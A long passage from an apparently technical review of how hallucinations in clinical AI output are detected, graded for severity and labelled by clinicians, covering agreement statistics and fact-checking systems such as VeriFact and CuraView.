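The first step requires clinical knowledge. For example, the invented "15 pack-year history" in the stomach-pain note could cause the patient to miss lung cancer screening. He is 54, smoked for about 15 years and quit ten years ago. In 2021, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended screening for people aged 50 to 80 who have at least 20 pack-years and either still smoke or quit within the past 15 years. If he smoked two packs a day, he has 30 pack-years and qualifies, but a doctor who trusts the note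 would not offer him screening. The claim is therefore critical, but a grader who doesn't know the threshold would probably call it supporting.

The rubric also raised the grades one model gave to 472 consultation points that a scribe could plausibly get wrong. It rated 51% of them critical without the rubric and 64% with it. Only 12 of the 472 were peripheral. These points were selected because errors seemed likely there, so ordinary errors may be milder. Still, if most flags have the top grade, clinicians can't use the grade to decide what to check first. A team should check how a rubric distributes grades across a sample of its own errors before building alerts on them.

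### Grading by wording

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Savan Doshi scores an answer by its wording rather than by the consequences of each error. The method searches for phrases in six categories: treatment directives, warnings against a drug or action, doses, urgency cues, high-risk medicines and overconfident assertions. Doshi set a weight for each phrase by hand. The score is the total weight of the phrases that appear, divided by 1 + log(1 + length), where length is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words).

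The division stops long answers from scoring high just because they contain more phrases. With natural logarithms, if "stop taking" had a weight of 3 and were the only match, a 50-token answer would score 0.61 and a 200-token answer would score 0.48.

The method is easy to run and inspect, but it ignores correctness, so it can score a safe answer as riskier than a dangerous one. In one of Doshi's test questions, a patient with a blood pressure of 170/100 asks whether to take extra medication. The sensible answer "Do not take an extra dose, and call your doctor today" is full of phrases that raise the score, while the dangerous answer "Yes, that should be fine" would probably score close to zero.

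Doshi adds a second measure, the similarity in meaning between question and answer, to find risky wording that has little to do with the question. The measure won't catch the dangerous "yes", because that answer is on topic.

The experiments also provide little evidence about current models, because Doshi ran 200 invented questions through three small, older models from the FLAN-T5 family. The largest gave treatment directives in 31% of its answers, and the middle one in 2.5%. Some of the paper's citations are also unreliable. For example, its reference list credits the wrong people for the study by Asgari and colleagues. A wording score could still help sort claims that a detector has already flagged, so that a clinician sees claims about doses before claims about dates.

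### The trouble with averages

*Detecting and Evaluating Medical Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the MediHall Score, an early attempt to combine detection and severity in one number, designed for models that describe medical images. A correct sentence gets 1.0, a minor hallucination 0.8, one caused by a misleading prompt 0.6, a wrong size or location 0.4, a critical hallucination 0.2 and a catastrophic one 0.0. A report's score is the average of its sentence scores.

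Two very different reports can get the same average. A ten-sentence report scores 0.9 whether it contains one catastrophic hallucination or five minor ones. The first might describe a tumour on a normal scan, while the second might get the type of scan wrong in several places. The 0.6 level, which covers errors caused by a misleading prompt, is also out of place on a severity scale, because such errors can be harmless or dangerous.

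The same problem affects a more careful study of real patients' records. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 summarise the notes from 100 emergency visits at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Reviewers found hallucinations in 42% of the summaries and omissions in 47%. They counted statements that contradicted the note separately, as inaccuracies, and found them in 10%. Only a third of the summaries had no errors.

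One senior emergency physician then scored each error for potential harm, from 0 (none) to 7 (death). The mean score was 0.57 for all errors and 0.42 for hallucinations. A reader might conclude from these figures that the summaries contained many errors but were nearly harmless.

Most of the errors were probably harmless, but one summary said that the patient had vertigo, "likely due to a stroke", when the diagnosis was migraine. The physician scored this error 6, for potentially severe permanent harm. The study lists 48 hallucinations in GPT-4's summaries with a mean score of 0.42, or about 20 points in total, so this one error accounts for 6 of those points. Two omissions scored 4. One summary left out that staff had triggered the hospital's stroke alert, and another left out a measurement of eye pressure.

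Averaging is also questionable because the numbers on the scale are ranks. In a mean, seven errors that could each cause inconvenience (1 point) count the same as one error that could kill (7 points). A clinic learns more from the count of errors at each level, with the worst ones described in full.

The UCSF figures also need adjusting before anyone applies them to live use, because 15 of the 48 hallucinations arose when the model filled gaps where software had removed identifying details from the records. The invented stroke arose the same way. Live hospital records don't have these gaps, but an inaudible answer in a recording leaves a similar one for an AI scribe to fill.

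*First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of advice on medical consultations, avoids this problem by reporting the share of cases with a potentially severe error, which ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across models. As a baseline, it reports that doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. Most of the models' severe errors were failures to recommend something the patient needed, which a check for hallucinated statements would not find.

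### Whether graders agree

A severity grade is of little use if another grader would have chosen a different one. Fox and colleagues first tested agreement between two successive models from the same family, which graded 171 possible errors without a rubric. The grades matched for 66% of the errors, but kappa was only 0.177 (interval 0.04 to 0.31). One model tended to grade more severely, and gave a critical grade to 37 of the 52 errors that the other graded as supporting.

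Two models that used the rubric reached a kappa of 0.662 (0.59 to 0.73) on 683 possible errors. The rubric was not the only change, since this second pair also came from different model families and graded a different, larger set.

The task was also easier the second time. In the first test, the researchers had matched items from separately written lists by meaning, so the two models could be grading slightly different descriptions of the same error. With the rubric, kappa on this harder task was 0.50 to 0.56, which is a fairer figure to compare with 0.177 and still a large improvement.

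Two models can agree and both be wrong, so clinicians also have to check the grades. A physician author and an independent clinician each regraded a sample of errors from the scribe census without seeing the rubric-based grades. They matched the existing grade in 25 of 32 cases and were never more than one grade away. This is encouraging, but the sample is small and the authors sell evaluation tools. On a three-grade scale, a difference of one grade can also separate an error that changes treatment from one that only makes the note worse. When the clinicians disagreed with the existing grades, the physician author always graded higher and the independent clinician always graded lower.

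Merging grades can increase agreement. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026), a study of errors in radiology reports, combines "critical" and "significant" errors into one class because the boundary between them can be subjective. This suits a team that only needs to know which errors matter clinically, but a team that wants different alert thresholds for different grades needs to keep the top grade separate and define that boundary clearly.

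A grading scheme also needs a rule for disagreements between graders. Fox and colleagues took the lower grade whenever their two models differed, which happened for 13.5% of the 683 items. This is cautious for research because it avoids inflating the number of critical errors, but it is risky in a clinic, where a dangerous error could lose its priority. In clinical use, a claim that either grader rates as critical should stay critical until a clinician has looked at it.

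## Working with clinicians to label errors and settle disagreements

A labelling guide and a severity scale remain drafts until several clinicians have tried them on the same notes. Two doctors can interpret the same rule differently, and a detector trained on their labels will reproduce the inconsistency. Developers need a procedure that reveals these differences early, while the guide is still easy to change, and settles any that remain.

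### The labelling behind the 1.47%

Asgari and colleagues based their hallucination rate on labels from 50 doctors, two of whom checked each note. At first the study team taught the doctors one to one. As the group grew, the team added a short online course with a questionnaire, and only doctors who answered it correctly could take part. The doctors explained each label in free text. When the two checking a note disagreed, a senior clinician with over 20 years' experience decided.

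The doctors received £5 per note. An average note had 29 sentences and its transcript had 110, so each note required about 139 judgements. A doctor who spent half an hour on a note earned £10 an hour. Two sets of labels for all 450 notes cost £4,500, not counting the senior clinician's time. To speed up the work, the labelling software highlighted the transcript passages that most resembled the sentence under review. The highlights could also mislead doctors, for example by drawing their attention to the clinician's proposal in the thumb spica consultation and away from the withdrawal.

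The senior reviewers belonged to the company's own team, so the company made the final decision on every disputed error. The article does not report how often the two doctors disagreed. If they disagreed often, the 1.47% largely reflects the senior reviewers' judgement.

### From pilot labels to a stable guide

Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, recommend that clinicians make their first ratings without seeing one another's labels or an automatic checker's verdict. They cite a mammography study in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. They also want teams to choose the method for settling disagreements in advance and to keep the original ratings. With these safeguards, the exchange between developers and clinicians can run like this:

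1. Two or more clinicians separately label the same few dozen notes and write a short reason for every flag.
2. The developers go through the disagreements and use the written reasons to sort them by cause: a clinician overlooked a passage, the guide was unclear, or the clinicians judged the medicine differently.
3. The clinicians discuss the unclear rules, and the developers revise the guide and add an example for each.
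4. The clinicians label a fresh batch, because reusing the old notes would test their memory of the discussion.
5. The team measures agreement on the independent labels, separately for each type of label, and repeats steps 2 to 4 where it is still low.
6. When agreement stops improving, the clinicians label the full set and a senior clinician settles the remaining disputes, with the transcript and both written reasons at hand.

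Developers need doctors' written reasons to tell whether a disagreement comes from a gap in the labeling guide or from a missed passage. Suppose a note records "chest pain for three days", and one doctor flags it as an error while another does not. If the first doctor wrote "patient said a few days" and the second wrote "close enough", the guide needs a rule about vague durations. If the second doctor wrote "patient says three days near the end", the first missed that passage and the guide can stay as it is.

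A team could adapt the wording of such a rule from a prompt that Fox and colleagues published for a language model that reviews notes. The model must judge whether a clinician would form "a meaningfully different understanding of the patient" from the note than the transcript supports. A duration the patient did not give counts as an error if it changes the clinical meaning. Under this rule, the doctors no longer argue about whether "three days" is a fair paraphrase, but they may still disagree about whether the difference matters.

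Reviewers can also settle disagreements themselves, without a senior clinician. Biro and colleagues had two reviewers classify each scribe error independently and then discuss any disagreements. Discussion brings out the reasons on both sides, but the more confident reviewer may simply prevail. Having a senior clinician decide is faster, but the labels can then reflect one person's habits.

In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation*, Moramarco and colleagues (2022) asked a lead clinician to recheck two human-written notes that other evaluators had already corrected. The lead clinician found nothing wrong with one note. In the other, the clinician agreed that two statements were incorrect, then went back to the recording. One of the statements described vomit as "bilious", a word the patient had never used. The clinician suggested that the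 doctor had written it out of habit, as a conventional term for vomit without warning signs. Other doctors would read "bilious" as green with bile, which can point to a blocked bowel. If an adjudicator accepts the word as harmless shorthand, the detector will learn to accept it too. Recording the adjudicator's reason at least lets someone reopen the decision.

### How far clinicians disagree

Agreement tends to be high when the question is whether something appears in a text. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) planted diagnoses in patient records and tested whether they carried over into summaries written by language models. Ratings of whether a diagnosis had carried over matched in 22 of 24 pairs, a kappa of 0.83. But a clinician accepted only 14 of the 24 planted diagnoses as errors, meaning possibilities the record did not support. Without this check, the other ten would have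 been mislabeled, because the researchers had chosen what to plant using diagnostic codes, which missed clinical nuance.

Clinicians agree less on whether an error matters. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) used a panel of five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist to judge whether planted errors were meaningful. Two panel members judged each error, and they agreed on 81 of 117 (69%). They disagreed most about subtle edits, where one reviewer thought the change would alter the patient's management and the other did not. The mix of professions may explain part of the disagreement.

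A panel of ten clinicians also disagreed about whether errors already flagged in clinical notes were genuine. According to Fox and colleagues, *Are automated documentation-error judges fit to measure ambient AI scribes?* (Bergman and colleagues, 2026) reported a Gwet's AC1 of 0.24 for the panel. AC1 is an alternative to kappa on the same scale. If the clinicians accepted about half of the flags, 0.24 means that two of them agreed about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Testing a detector against only one of these clinicians would therefore mostly measure how closely it matches that clinician's judgment.

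Clinicians can still disagree about errors when they share a specialty and guidelines. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts. The urologists reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's flags were meaningful, so the auditor's measured accuracy depended on whose labels were used as the reference.

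Raters with heavy workloads can disagree because of careless mistakes as well as real differences in judgment. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries* (Munnee, Malumi and colleagues, 2026), three physicians and a nurse scored health workers' answers to patients' questions. The health workers, in Lagos, Nigeria, had written the answers with and without help from ChatGPT-3.5, an older model. The raters attended a shared orientation, did not know how each answer was produced, and justified their scores in writing. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on safety and five other qualities. The panel had five days to score 1,080 answers, or 216 a day if each rater scored them all. Tired raters can overlook an unsafe sentence even when they agree on what is unsafe.

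Ratings of a note's general quality can be nearly useless. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which raters scored 220 emergency department notes twice on a nine-item quality questionnaire. The correlation between the two scores was 0.07, so one score barely predicted the other. Clinicians have less room to disagree when they are asked a narrow question about one claim.

### Why raw agreement, kappa and AC1 differ

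Studies that report different agreement statistics can't be ranked against each other, because the same labels can produce very different values. Suppose that two raters check 200 sentences:

| | Rater B flags | Rater B does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A flags | 4 | 5 |
| Rater A does not flag | 5 | 186 |

They agree on 190 of the 200 sentences (95%), and each flags nine (4.5%). AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently.

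Kappa corrects for the agreement two raters would reach by chance if each flagged 4.5% of sentences at random. They would both flag a sentence with probability 0.045² and both pass it with probability 0.955², for a total chance agreement of 0.914. With observed agreement of 0.95, kappa is (0.95 − 0.914) / (1 − 0.914), or about 0.42.

For AC1, chance agreement is 2 × 0.045 × 0.955, or 0.086. AC1 is therefore (0.95 − 0.086) / (1 − 0.086), or about 0.95.

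The gap between kappa and AC1 comes from the 186 sentences that neither rater flagged. Kappa attributes most of that agreement to chance. AC1 is based on the assumption that raters guess only on hard sentences, and that few sentences are hard when almost all sentences get the same label. As errors become rarer, the agreement expected by chance approaches 100% under kappa and zero under AC1.

Kappa and AC1 can both mislead when errors are rare. Kappa can fall just because a batch contains fewer errors, even if the raters work as carefully as before. AC1 can be high even when the raters agree on little except the error-free sentences. In a constructed example from Abou Mrad and colleagues, five of 100 notes are unsafe. One LLM judge flags nothing, while another flags all five unsafe notes and five safe ones. Both match the clinicians on 95 notes. Kappa is 0 for the first judge and 0.64 for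 the second. AC1 is about 0.95 for the first and 0.94 for the second, so the judge that misses every unsafe note scores slightly higher.

A developer mainly wants to know whether a second clinician would confirm a flag. In the 200-sentence example, each rater flagged nine sentences and the other confirmed four of them, or 44%. A team should report this share and the full table alongside whichever agreement coefficient it uses. The example's AC1 of 0.95 is not comparable to the 0.24 from Bergman and colleagues, because their ten clinicians judged only flagged errors, while the example includes many sentences that neither rater flagged, which raise AC1.

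The choice of agreement statistic also depends on which raters labeled which items. *When Rubrics Fail* notes that Cohen's kappa, the usual version, assumes that the same two people label every item. If the pairs are drawn from a pool and change between items, there is no fixed pair whose chance agreement can be calculated. Fleiss kappa, a version for larger groups of raters, suits a pool better because it needs only the agreement on each item and the overall share of "yes" answers. The study reported the raw agreement of 69% as the more stable figure.

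### Disagreements to settle and disagreements to keep

Abou Mrad and colleagues separate questions that have one right answer from questions on which clinicians can reasonably disagree. For example, a note either preserved the instruction to seek emergency care or it did not, so if clinicians disagree about that, at least one of them has made a mistake and adjudication should correct it. But clinicians can have good reasons to disagree about whether a note is complete enough, and a single final label would hide that disagreement.

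A team can tell a labelling mistake from a difference in judgement by checking whether a passage in the reference settles the dispute. If a doctor can settle it by pointing to the line where the patient says "three days", one of the labels was a mistake. If both doctors accept what the patient said but still disagree about whether the error would change treatment, rereading will not help. Over many labels, careless mistakes are spread across all kinds of claims, while differences in judgement tend to recur on the same kind. For example, surgeons may consistently grade one type of omission as more serious than family doctors do.

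Developers can preserve disagreements by storing each clinician's label and the reason for it. If two of three clinicians call an error critical, developers can then train the detector with a target probability of 67% instead of the single label "critical". They can't do this if the file contains only the adjudicated answer, because a two-to-one vote then looks the same as a unanimous one.

Testing also has to account for disagreement among clinicians. On questions with one right answer, Abou Mrad and colleagues compare an LLM judge with the adjudicated label. On questions with several defensible answers, they require only that the judge fall within the range of the clinicians' ratings. They also want results reported separately for cases where clinicians agreed and cases where they disagreed, and a check on whether another defensible set of labels would change the conclusion. If a detector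 does well when clinicians agree and poorly when they disagree, the problem may not be one that more training could fix.

For a risk-graded classifier, most disagreements about whether something is in the transcript should be settled, while many disagreements about severity should be kept.

### Feeding expert reasoning into a detector

A detector could learn from the reasoning clinicians use to identify wrong statements, as well as from their labels. Agarwal, Jin and colleagues tested this idea in *MEDHALU*, using answers to patients' questions. They had GPT-3.5 write deliberately hallucinated answers alongside correct ones, 2,077 in all. They asked 30 people with degrees in medicine or health, 30 laypeople and several language models to find the hallucinations. The human groups worked on a sample of 500 answers.

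The score was macro-F1, which averages F1 over the hallucinated and the correct answers. F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value in one number between 0 and 1. The experts scored 0.70, laypeople 0.57 and GPT-4, now an old model, 0.56. The experts said they combined their own knowledge with lookups in trusted sources such as UpToDate, a reference work for doctors, and the NHS website. Adding expert reasoning to the prompt raised GPT-4's score by 6.3 points on average, which would still leave it below the experts.

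The experts scored 0.79 on short questions from a health website but only 0.57 on longer questions the public had sent to the US National Library of Medicine. They had two hours for 50 answers, or 2.4 minutes each, which left little time to look things up. The reference labels are also uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues report a kappa of 0.83 between the experts and the intended labels, but the experts' accuracy in the detection test was at most 81%. Kappa can't exceed raw agreement, so the two figures can't come from the same comparison.

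Expert reasoning helps a detector check many answers only if it is general. If an expert has to explain what is wrong with each answer, the expert has already found the errors the detector was meant to find. A general rule such as "look up every drug name" can apply to thousands of answers.

Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026), in *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, built such rules into a detector for mental health chatbots. Their labellers were clinicians, administrators, patients and carers. Three people from different groups had to agree on each label, and a senior expert settled disputes. They found 87 hallucinations (2%) among 4,418 answers. In one example, a chatbot recommends "Anxiolyze-500", a drug that does not exist.

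GPT-4o-mini, used alone as a judge, reached 54.6% accuracy on this material. It raised no false alarms but found only 9.3% of the hallucinations. The researchers then worked with experts to break the judgment into smaller questions. A language model scored each answer on whether its statements contradict each other, whether the drugs and other things it names plausibly exist, whether its facts are right, how much it hedges, and whether its tone is professional. A statistical classifier learned from the labelled examples how to weigh these scores and the original judge's score.

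| Method | F1 for hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Plain LLM judge (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.17 |
| Classifier on the expert-designed scores alone | 0.60 |
| Classifier on answer length, hedging words and punctuation, with no language model | 0.66 |
| Classifier on the expert-designed scores plus the judge's scores | 0.72 |
| Classifier on one probability from Llama 3.3 70B plus simple text statistics | 0.73 |

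Hussain and colleagues credit the improvement to the experts' features, but their own comparisons suggest the labels mattered more. A classifier that only counted words and punctuation achieved most of the improvement and did better than the expert-designed scores alone. A single probability from an open model did as well as the full set of features. The successful methods were all trained on examples that people had labelled. The expert-designed scores also let a reviewer see why the detector flagged an answer, and a reason such as "this drug may not exist" is more useful than "72% likely to be wrong".

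The F1 of 0.72 also comes from an artificial mix of answers, about half of them hallucinated. That proportion follows from the results of a judge with no false alarms, 9.3% sensitivity and 54.6% accuracy. At the true rate of 2%, the expert-designed detector's positive predictive value would fall from 77% to about 6%, or roughly 15 false alarms for every hallucination it correctly flags.

The study also compared individual people's labels with the consensus labels. Licensed mental health providers scored an F1 of 0.43, patients 0.62 and the general public 0.67. The general public did best without being chosen for experience of mental illness, although Hussain and colleagues suggest that such experience helps people judge these answers. The groups were small, with only nine licensed providers. The researchers had also excluded 178 of the 233 participants for scoring below 0.2, some of whom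 had seen no hallucinations. These results are too weak to justify replacing clinicians, but they suggest that a professional licence alone does not make someone a good labeller. A qualifying test like the one Asgari and colleagues used is a better way to choose labellers.

### Choosing cases when experts are short of time

Expert time is scarce even in research. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a review of 49 healthcare studies that used LLM judges, of which 13 had no expert check and the rest used a median of three experts. A team can save clinicians' time by having trained non-clinicians check whether words appear in the transcript. Clinicians can then concentrate on claims that could be critical, those where the detector has low confidence, and those where labels or detector results conflict.

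These cases alone would give a distorted picture, because a detector can't refer errors it misses. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore call for random checks of unflagged cases and of cases with full agreement, since agreement may reflect a shared mistake. Clinicians can all miss the same errors. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer reported errors in 24.4% of the same notes. False alarms may explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

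The queue should also mix flagged and unflagged claims without marking which is which, because people who expect errors may tend to confirm them. The blinded checks in the scribe census don't rule this out, since the two clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw.

The team then has to analyse the targeted and random cases separately. Suppose a detector marks 300 of 10,000 claims as risky or uncertain, and a clinician has time to check 200. The clinician checks 120 of the marked claims and finds 60 errors, then checks 80 random claims from the other 9,700 and finds one. Pooling the results greatly overestimates the error rate, at 30.5%. Applying each group's error rate to all the claims in that group gives about 150 errors among the marked claims and about 121 among the rest, an overall rate of 2.7%. Nearly half of the estimated errors are in claims that the detector did not mark.

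The estimated number of errors among the unmarked claims is very uncertain. With one error found in 80 claims, the 95% interval runs from about 3 errors to about 650. Checking all 180 remaining marked claims would not narrow this interval, so the clinician's next free hour should go to randomly chosen unmarked claims.

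## Checking statements against the patient record and medical sources

Checking generated text by hand takes clinicians a lot of time. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) tested a program that checks hospital summaries against the patient's record. For the test, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements, with three clinicians labelling each statement. Each label took about 2.4 minutes. At that rate, one clinician would need more than an hour to check the typical model-written summary, which contained 28 claims.

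Programs like VeriFact check text against the patient record in four steps. They split the text into claims, retrieve the parts of the record relevant to each claim, classify the claim as supported, contradicted or not mentioned by this evidence, and combine the results.

### One sentence through the four steps

One of the model-written summaries, about a 77-year-old man with a bile duct infection, contains the sentence "Due to worsening septic shock, the patient required vasopressors and was intubated." Vasopressors are drugs that raise blood pressure, and intubation means inserting a breathing tube.

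A language model first splits the sentence into claims, one of which is that the patient was intubated due to worsening septic shock. Splitting can lose the part that is wrong. If the model had produced "the patient had septic shock" and "the patient was intubated", the record would probably support both, and the causal link between them would go unchecked. Splitting can also create errors. Another summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and then the conditions they had ruled out. From this the model extracted the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eye, which that test cannot detect.

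VeriFact then searches the patient's record for the facts closest in meaning to the claim. It has already split the patient's other notes into short facts and stored each as a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For the intubation claim, it found nurses' entries that the patient "was intubated for the procedure" and that the tube came out shortly after he returned to intensive care. A poorer search might have returned only entries about septic shock, and the claim would have looked plausible.

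Next, an LLM judge compares the claim with the retrieved facts. Here it correctly answered "Not Supported", because the record gives a different reason for the tube. The same judge can also accept a causal claim on too little evidence. It answered "Supported" to the claim that a patient's altered mental state came from taking Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone. It cited a nurse's entry that recorded the mix-up but did not call it the cause. In their entries, the doctors mostly attributed his state to an infection, although one added that his pain medicines might have contributed.

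The last step combines the verdicts. VeriFact labelled 27 of the summary's 30 claims as supported, so its score sheet begins with "90% Supported", which doesn't show that the reason for intubation is wrong. Verdicts from different parts of a long record also need combining. The checker in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) divides the record into chunks and accepts a claim if at least one chunk fully supports it. If one early note listed septic shock as the reason for intubation and five later notes corrected it, this rule would still accept septic shock as the reason. It would also reject a true claim whose details are split between two chunks. A safer rule would be to check any claim with conflicting chunks a second time, reading the conflicting entries together in date order.

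### VeriFact's agreement with clinicians

Chung and colleagues used the records of 100 patients from MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston hospital. They checked two versions of each patient's "brief hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that recounts the stay. One was written by a doctor and the other by Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024. The same model also served as the splitter and the judge. Three clinicians set the reference labels by majority vote, and other clinicians settled the 478 statements on which all three differed.

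The table shows the best result among the 72 combinations of search and formatting settings.

| Agreement | Model-written, claims | Model-written, sentences | Doctor-written, claims | Doctor-written, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clinicians with each other | 88.5% | 84.7% | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| VeriFact with the reference label | 88.8% | 92.7% | 64.9% | 66.8% |
| The same, with both negative verdicts merged | 89.3% | 92.8% | 79.2% | 78.5% |

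For the final version, published in *NEJM AI*, the team tried newer open models as judges. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) lists models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 families and a slightly smaller set of 13,070 statements. The best configuration agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of statements, and Fox and colleagues quote an interval of 92.3% to 94.0%. HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) compares this with the clinicians' 88.5% and reports the researchers' view that automated checking can be more consistent than manual review.

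The two percentages aren't directly comparable, though, because the 88.5% compares one clinician with another, while the 93.2% compares VeriFact with a majority vote, which smooths out individual mistakes. If the clinicians' disagreements were mostly two-to-one splits, each clinician matched the majority on about 94% of the model-written claims, on average. That figure is slightly inflated because each clinician's own vote counted towards the majority. Still, it gives no reason to think that VeriFact matches the majority more often than a clinician does.

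High agreement is also easy to reach when nearly every claim is correct. The clinicians' raw agreement of 88.5% and AC1 of 0.88 are consistent only if they labelled at least about 91% of the model-written claims as supported. A program that always answered "supported" would therefore have scored roughly 91% or more on these claims without finding a single error, compared with VeriFact's 88.8%.

Clinicians agreed much less on "Not Supported" and "Not Addressed" than they did overall. On model-written claims that at least one clinician had labelled "Supported", agreement was 88.7%. The equivalent figures were 34.0% for "Not Supported" and 31.1% for "Not Addressed". When three people split two to one, one of the three possible pairs agrees, which gives 33%. These two figures are close to that, so when one clinician chose either label, all three rarely did.

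VeriFact also didn't reliably distinguish between its two negative verdicts. "Not Supported" covers claims that the record contradicts or only partly supports, and "Not Addressed" covers claims that it doesn't mention. In the bile-duct case, VeriFact labelled the claim about a history of cardiomyopathy, a heart muscle disease, "Not Supported", with the explanation that the retrieved facts did not mention it. It gave the same explanation for the claim about vomiting but labelled that one "Not Addressed". Merging the two verdicts barely changes agreement on model-written text but raises it by 14 points on doctor-written claims.

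Later work on the same data shows that the errors are hard to find. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) describes a different checker, trained on data where about 8% of claims were "Not Supported". Its individual "Not Supported" verdicts had a precision of about 0.29 and a recall of about 0.18. At those rates, if 1,000 claims included 80 such errors, the checker would flag about 50 claims, about 14 of them correctly, and miss the other 66 errors.

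VeriFact can't detect omissions, because it starts from what the summary contains. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, including Chung (2025), had clinicians list the key facts for each patient, and several language models then voted on whether the summary included each fact. The vote agreed with a panel of physicians at a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single expert. This method still requires someone to write the list for every patient.

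### CuraView and its patient graph

*CuraView* organises the record as a graph before searching it. A language model extracts nine kinds of item, including diagnoses, drugs and test results, and connects them with ten kinds of link, such as "prescribed" or "contraindicated with". The graph is used because a claim about a drug may depend on an allergy in one table and a stop order in another, and a search for similar text can miss that connection. Standard prompts gave poor graphs. In one example, they produced 240 items in seven disconnected pieces, with three separate entries for the same patient. Prompts adapted to medical records reduced this to 58 items in a single connected graph.

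For each sentence of a summary, the program retrieves the 20 most similar items and their direct neighbours. A judge model then explains its reasoning, decides whether the sentence is hallucinated, names the type of error and assigns one of four evidence grades:

| Grade | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E4 | The record contradicts the sentence | Aspirin 325 mg, when the record has 81 mg |
| E3 | No contradiction, but support is below a set threshold | An appendectomy that appears nowhere |
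| E2 | Enough support, but only indirect | "Has diabetes", when the record lists only long-term metformin |
| E1 | Enough support, stated explicitly | A diagnosis that matches a code in the record |

E3 and E4 count as hallucinations. The program rejects inconsistent answers, such as a hallucination graded E1 or an E4 that cites no conflicting entry, and requests a new answer up to three times. This guards against contradictions like those documented in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026), where some checkers gave reasoning that the evidence refuted a claim but labelled it "Supported". Other checkers in that paper cited passages that did not exist. Requiring an exact quotation, as *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* does, lets ordinary software catch invented passages by searching for the quoted words.

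To test its checker, the CuraView team had a language model rewrite sentences from real emergency patients' discharge summaries (40% of them by default) to introduce seven kinds of error: wrong diagnoses, wrong drugs or doses, wrong test results, wrong vital signs, wrong dates, reversed negations, and invented events. The team trained the checker on examples from 200 patients and tested it on 1,103 sentences from another 50. In the table, Qwen3-14B is a small model that a hospital can run on its own computer, and Qwen3-Plus is a larger commercial one.

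| Checker | E4 recall | E4 precision | E4 F1 | E3 and E4 together, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B with the graph, no extra training | 0.430 | 0.779 | 0.554 | 0.777 |
| Qwen3-14B with the graph, trained on filtered examples | 0.909 | 0.765 | 0.831 | 0.823 |
| Qwen3-Plus with the graph, no extra training | 0.745 | 0.842 | 0.791 | 0.658 |
| Qwen3-Plus with plain text search | – | – | – | 0.639 |

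*CuraView* emphasises that training raised F1 on contradictions from 0.554 to 0.831, a 50% relative improvement. F1 across all hallucinations rose less, from 0.777 to 0.823. The untrained model already found 75% of the errors, so training seems to have taught it mainly to grade contradictions as E4.

The graph itself helped only slightly. With the same commercial model as judge, F1 was 0.639 with plain text search and 0.658 with the graph, so most of the trained system's lead over that baseline must come from the choice of model and the training. The team reports that building the graph with the adapted prompts instead of standard ones improved F1 by 43%. This shows that a poorly built graph hurts performance, but it doesn't show that a good one is much better than plain text search.

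The artificial errors also make the results hard to apply to real notes. Six of the seven kinds replace a true detail with a false one, so the record normally contains the true detail and contradicts the false one. But language models often invent things the record doesn't mention, and these fabrications were the most common class that Asgari and colleagues found. The test also contained far more errors than real notes do. If 40% of the test sentences were wrong, the trained checker flagged about 13% of the correct ones. In notes where 1.5% of sentences contain an error, the same checker would raise about ten false alarms for each real error.

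### Evidence grades and severity grades

*CuraView* grades errors by what the patient record contains rather than by the harm they could cause, so the same error can get different grades. An invented aspirin allergy is E4 if the record lists "no known drug allergies" and E3 if the allergy field is blank, though the danger is the same.

Errors with the same grade can also differ widely in severity. The team's examples of E4 include both a fourfold aspirin dose and an admission date that is ten days off. Some harmful errors are graded below E3. A patient may take metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome, a hormonal disorder, without having diabetes. A summary that says she has diabetes would get E2 and pass as correct, and the false diagnosis could carry over into her later records.

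The evidence grade is still useful because it shows how to resolve the flag. For an E4, the program can display the conflicting entry, and the clinician decides whether the statement or the entry is right. For an E3, there is no entry to display, so the clinician has to rely on memory or ask a colleague or the patient. A separate severity grade should determine the order in which the clinician handles the flags.

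### Checking answers against medical sources

For a chatbot's answer to a general medical question, the evidence has to come from guidelines and studies. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* uses the same steps and also corrects errors. The system splits the answer into facts, retrieves seven passages from medical documents for each, and labels the fact true or false. It rewrites the false ones and checks them again, up to three times, then reassembles the answer.

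Such a repair is only as reliable as the documents it uses. In 2021, the US threshold for lung cancer screening fell from 30 pack-years to 20. A checker that retrieves the old guideline would mark the correct answer of 20 as false and change it to 30. Each document therefore needs a date and an owner who removes it when a new version appears. This also applies to detectors such as CHECK, which combines a medical database with measures of the model's uncertainty.

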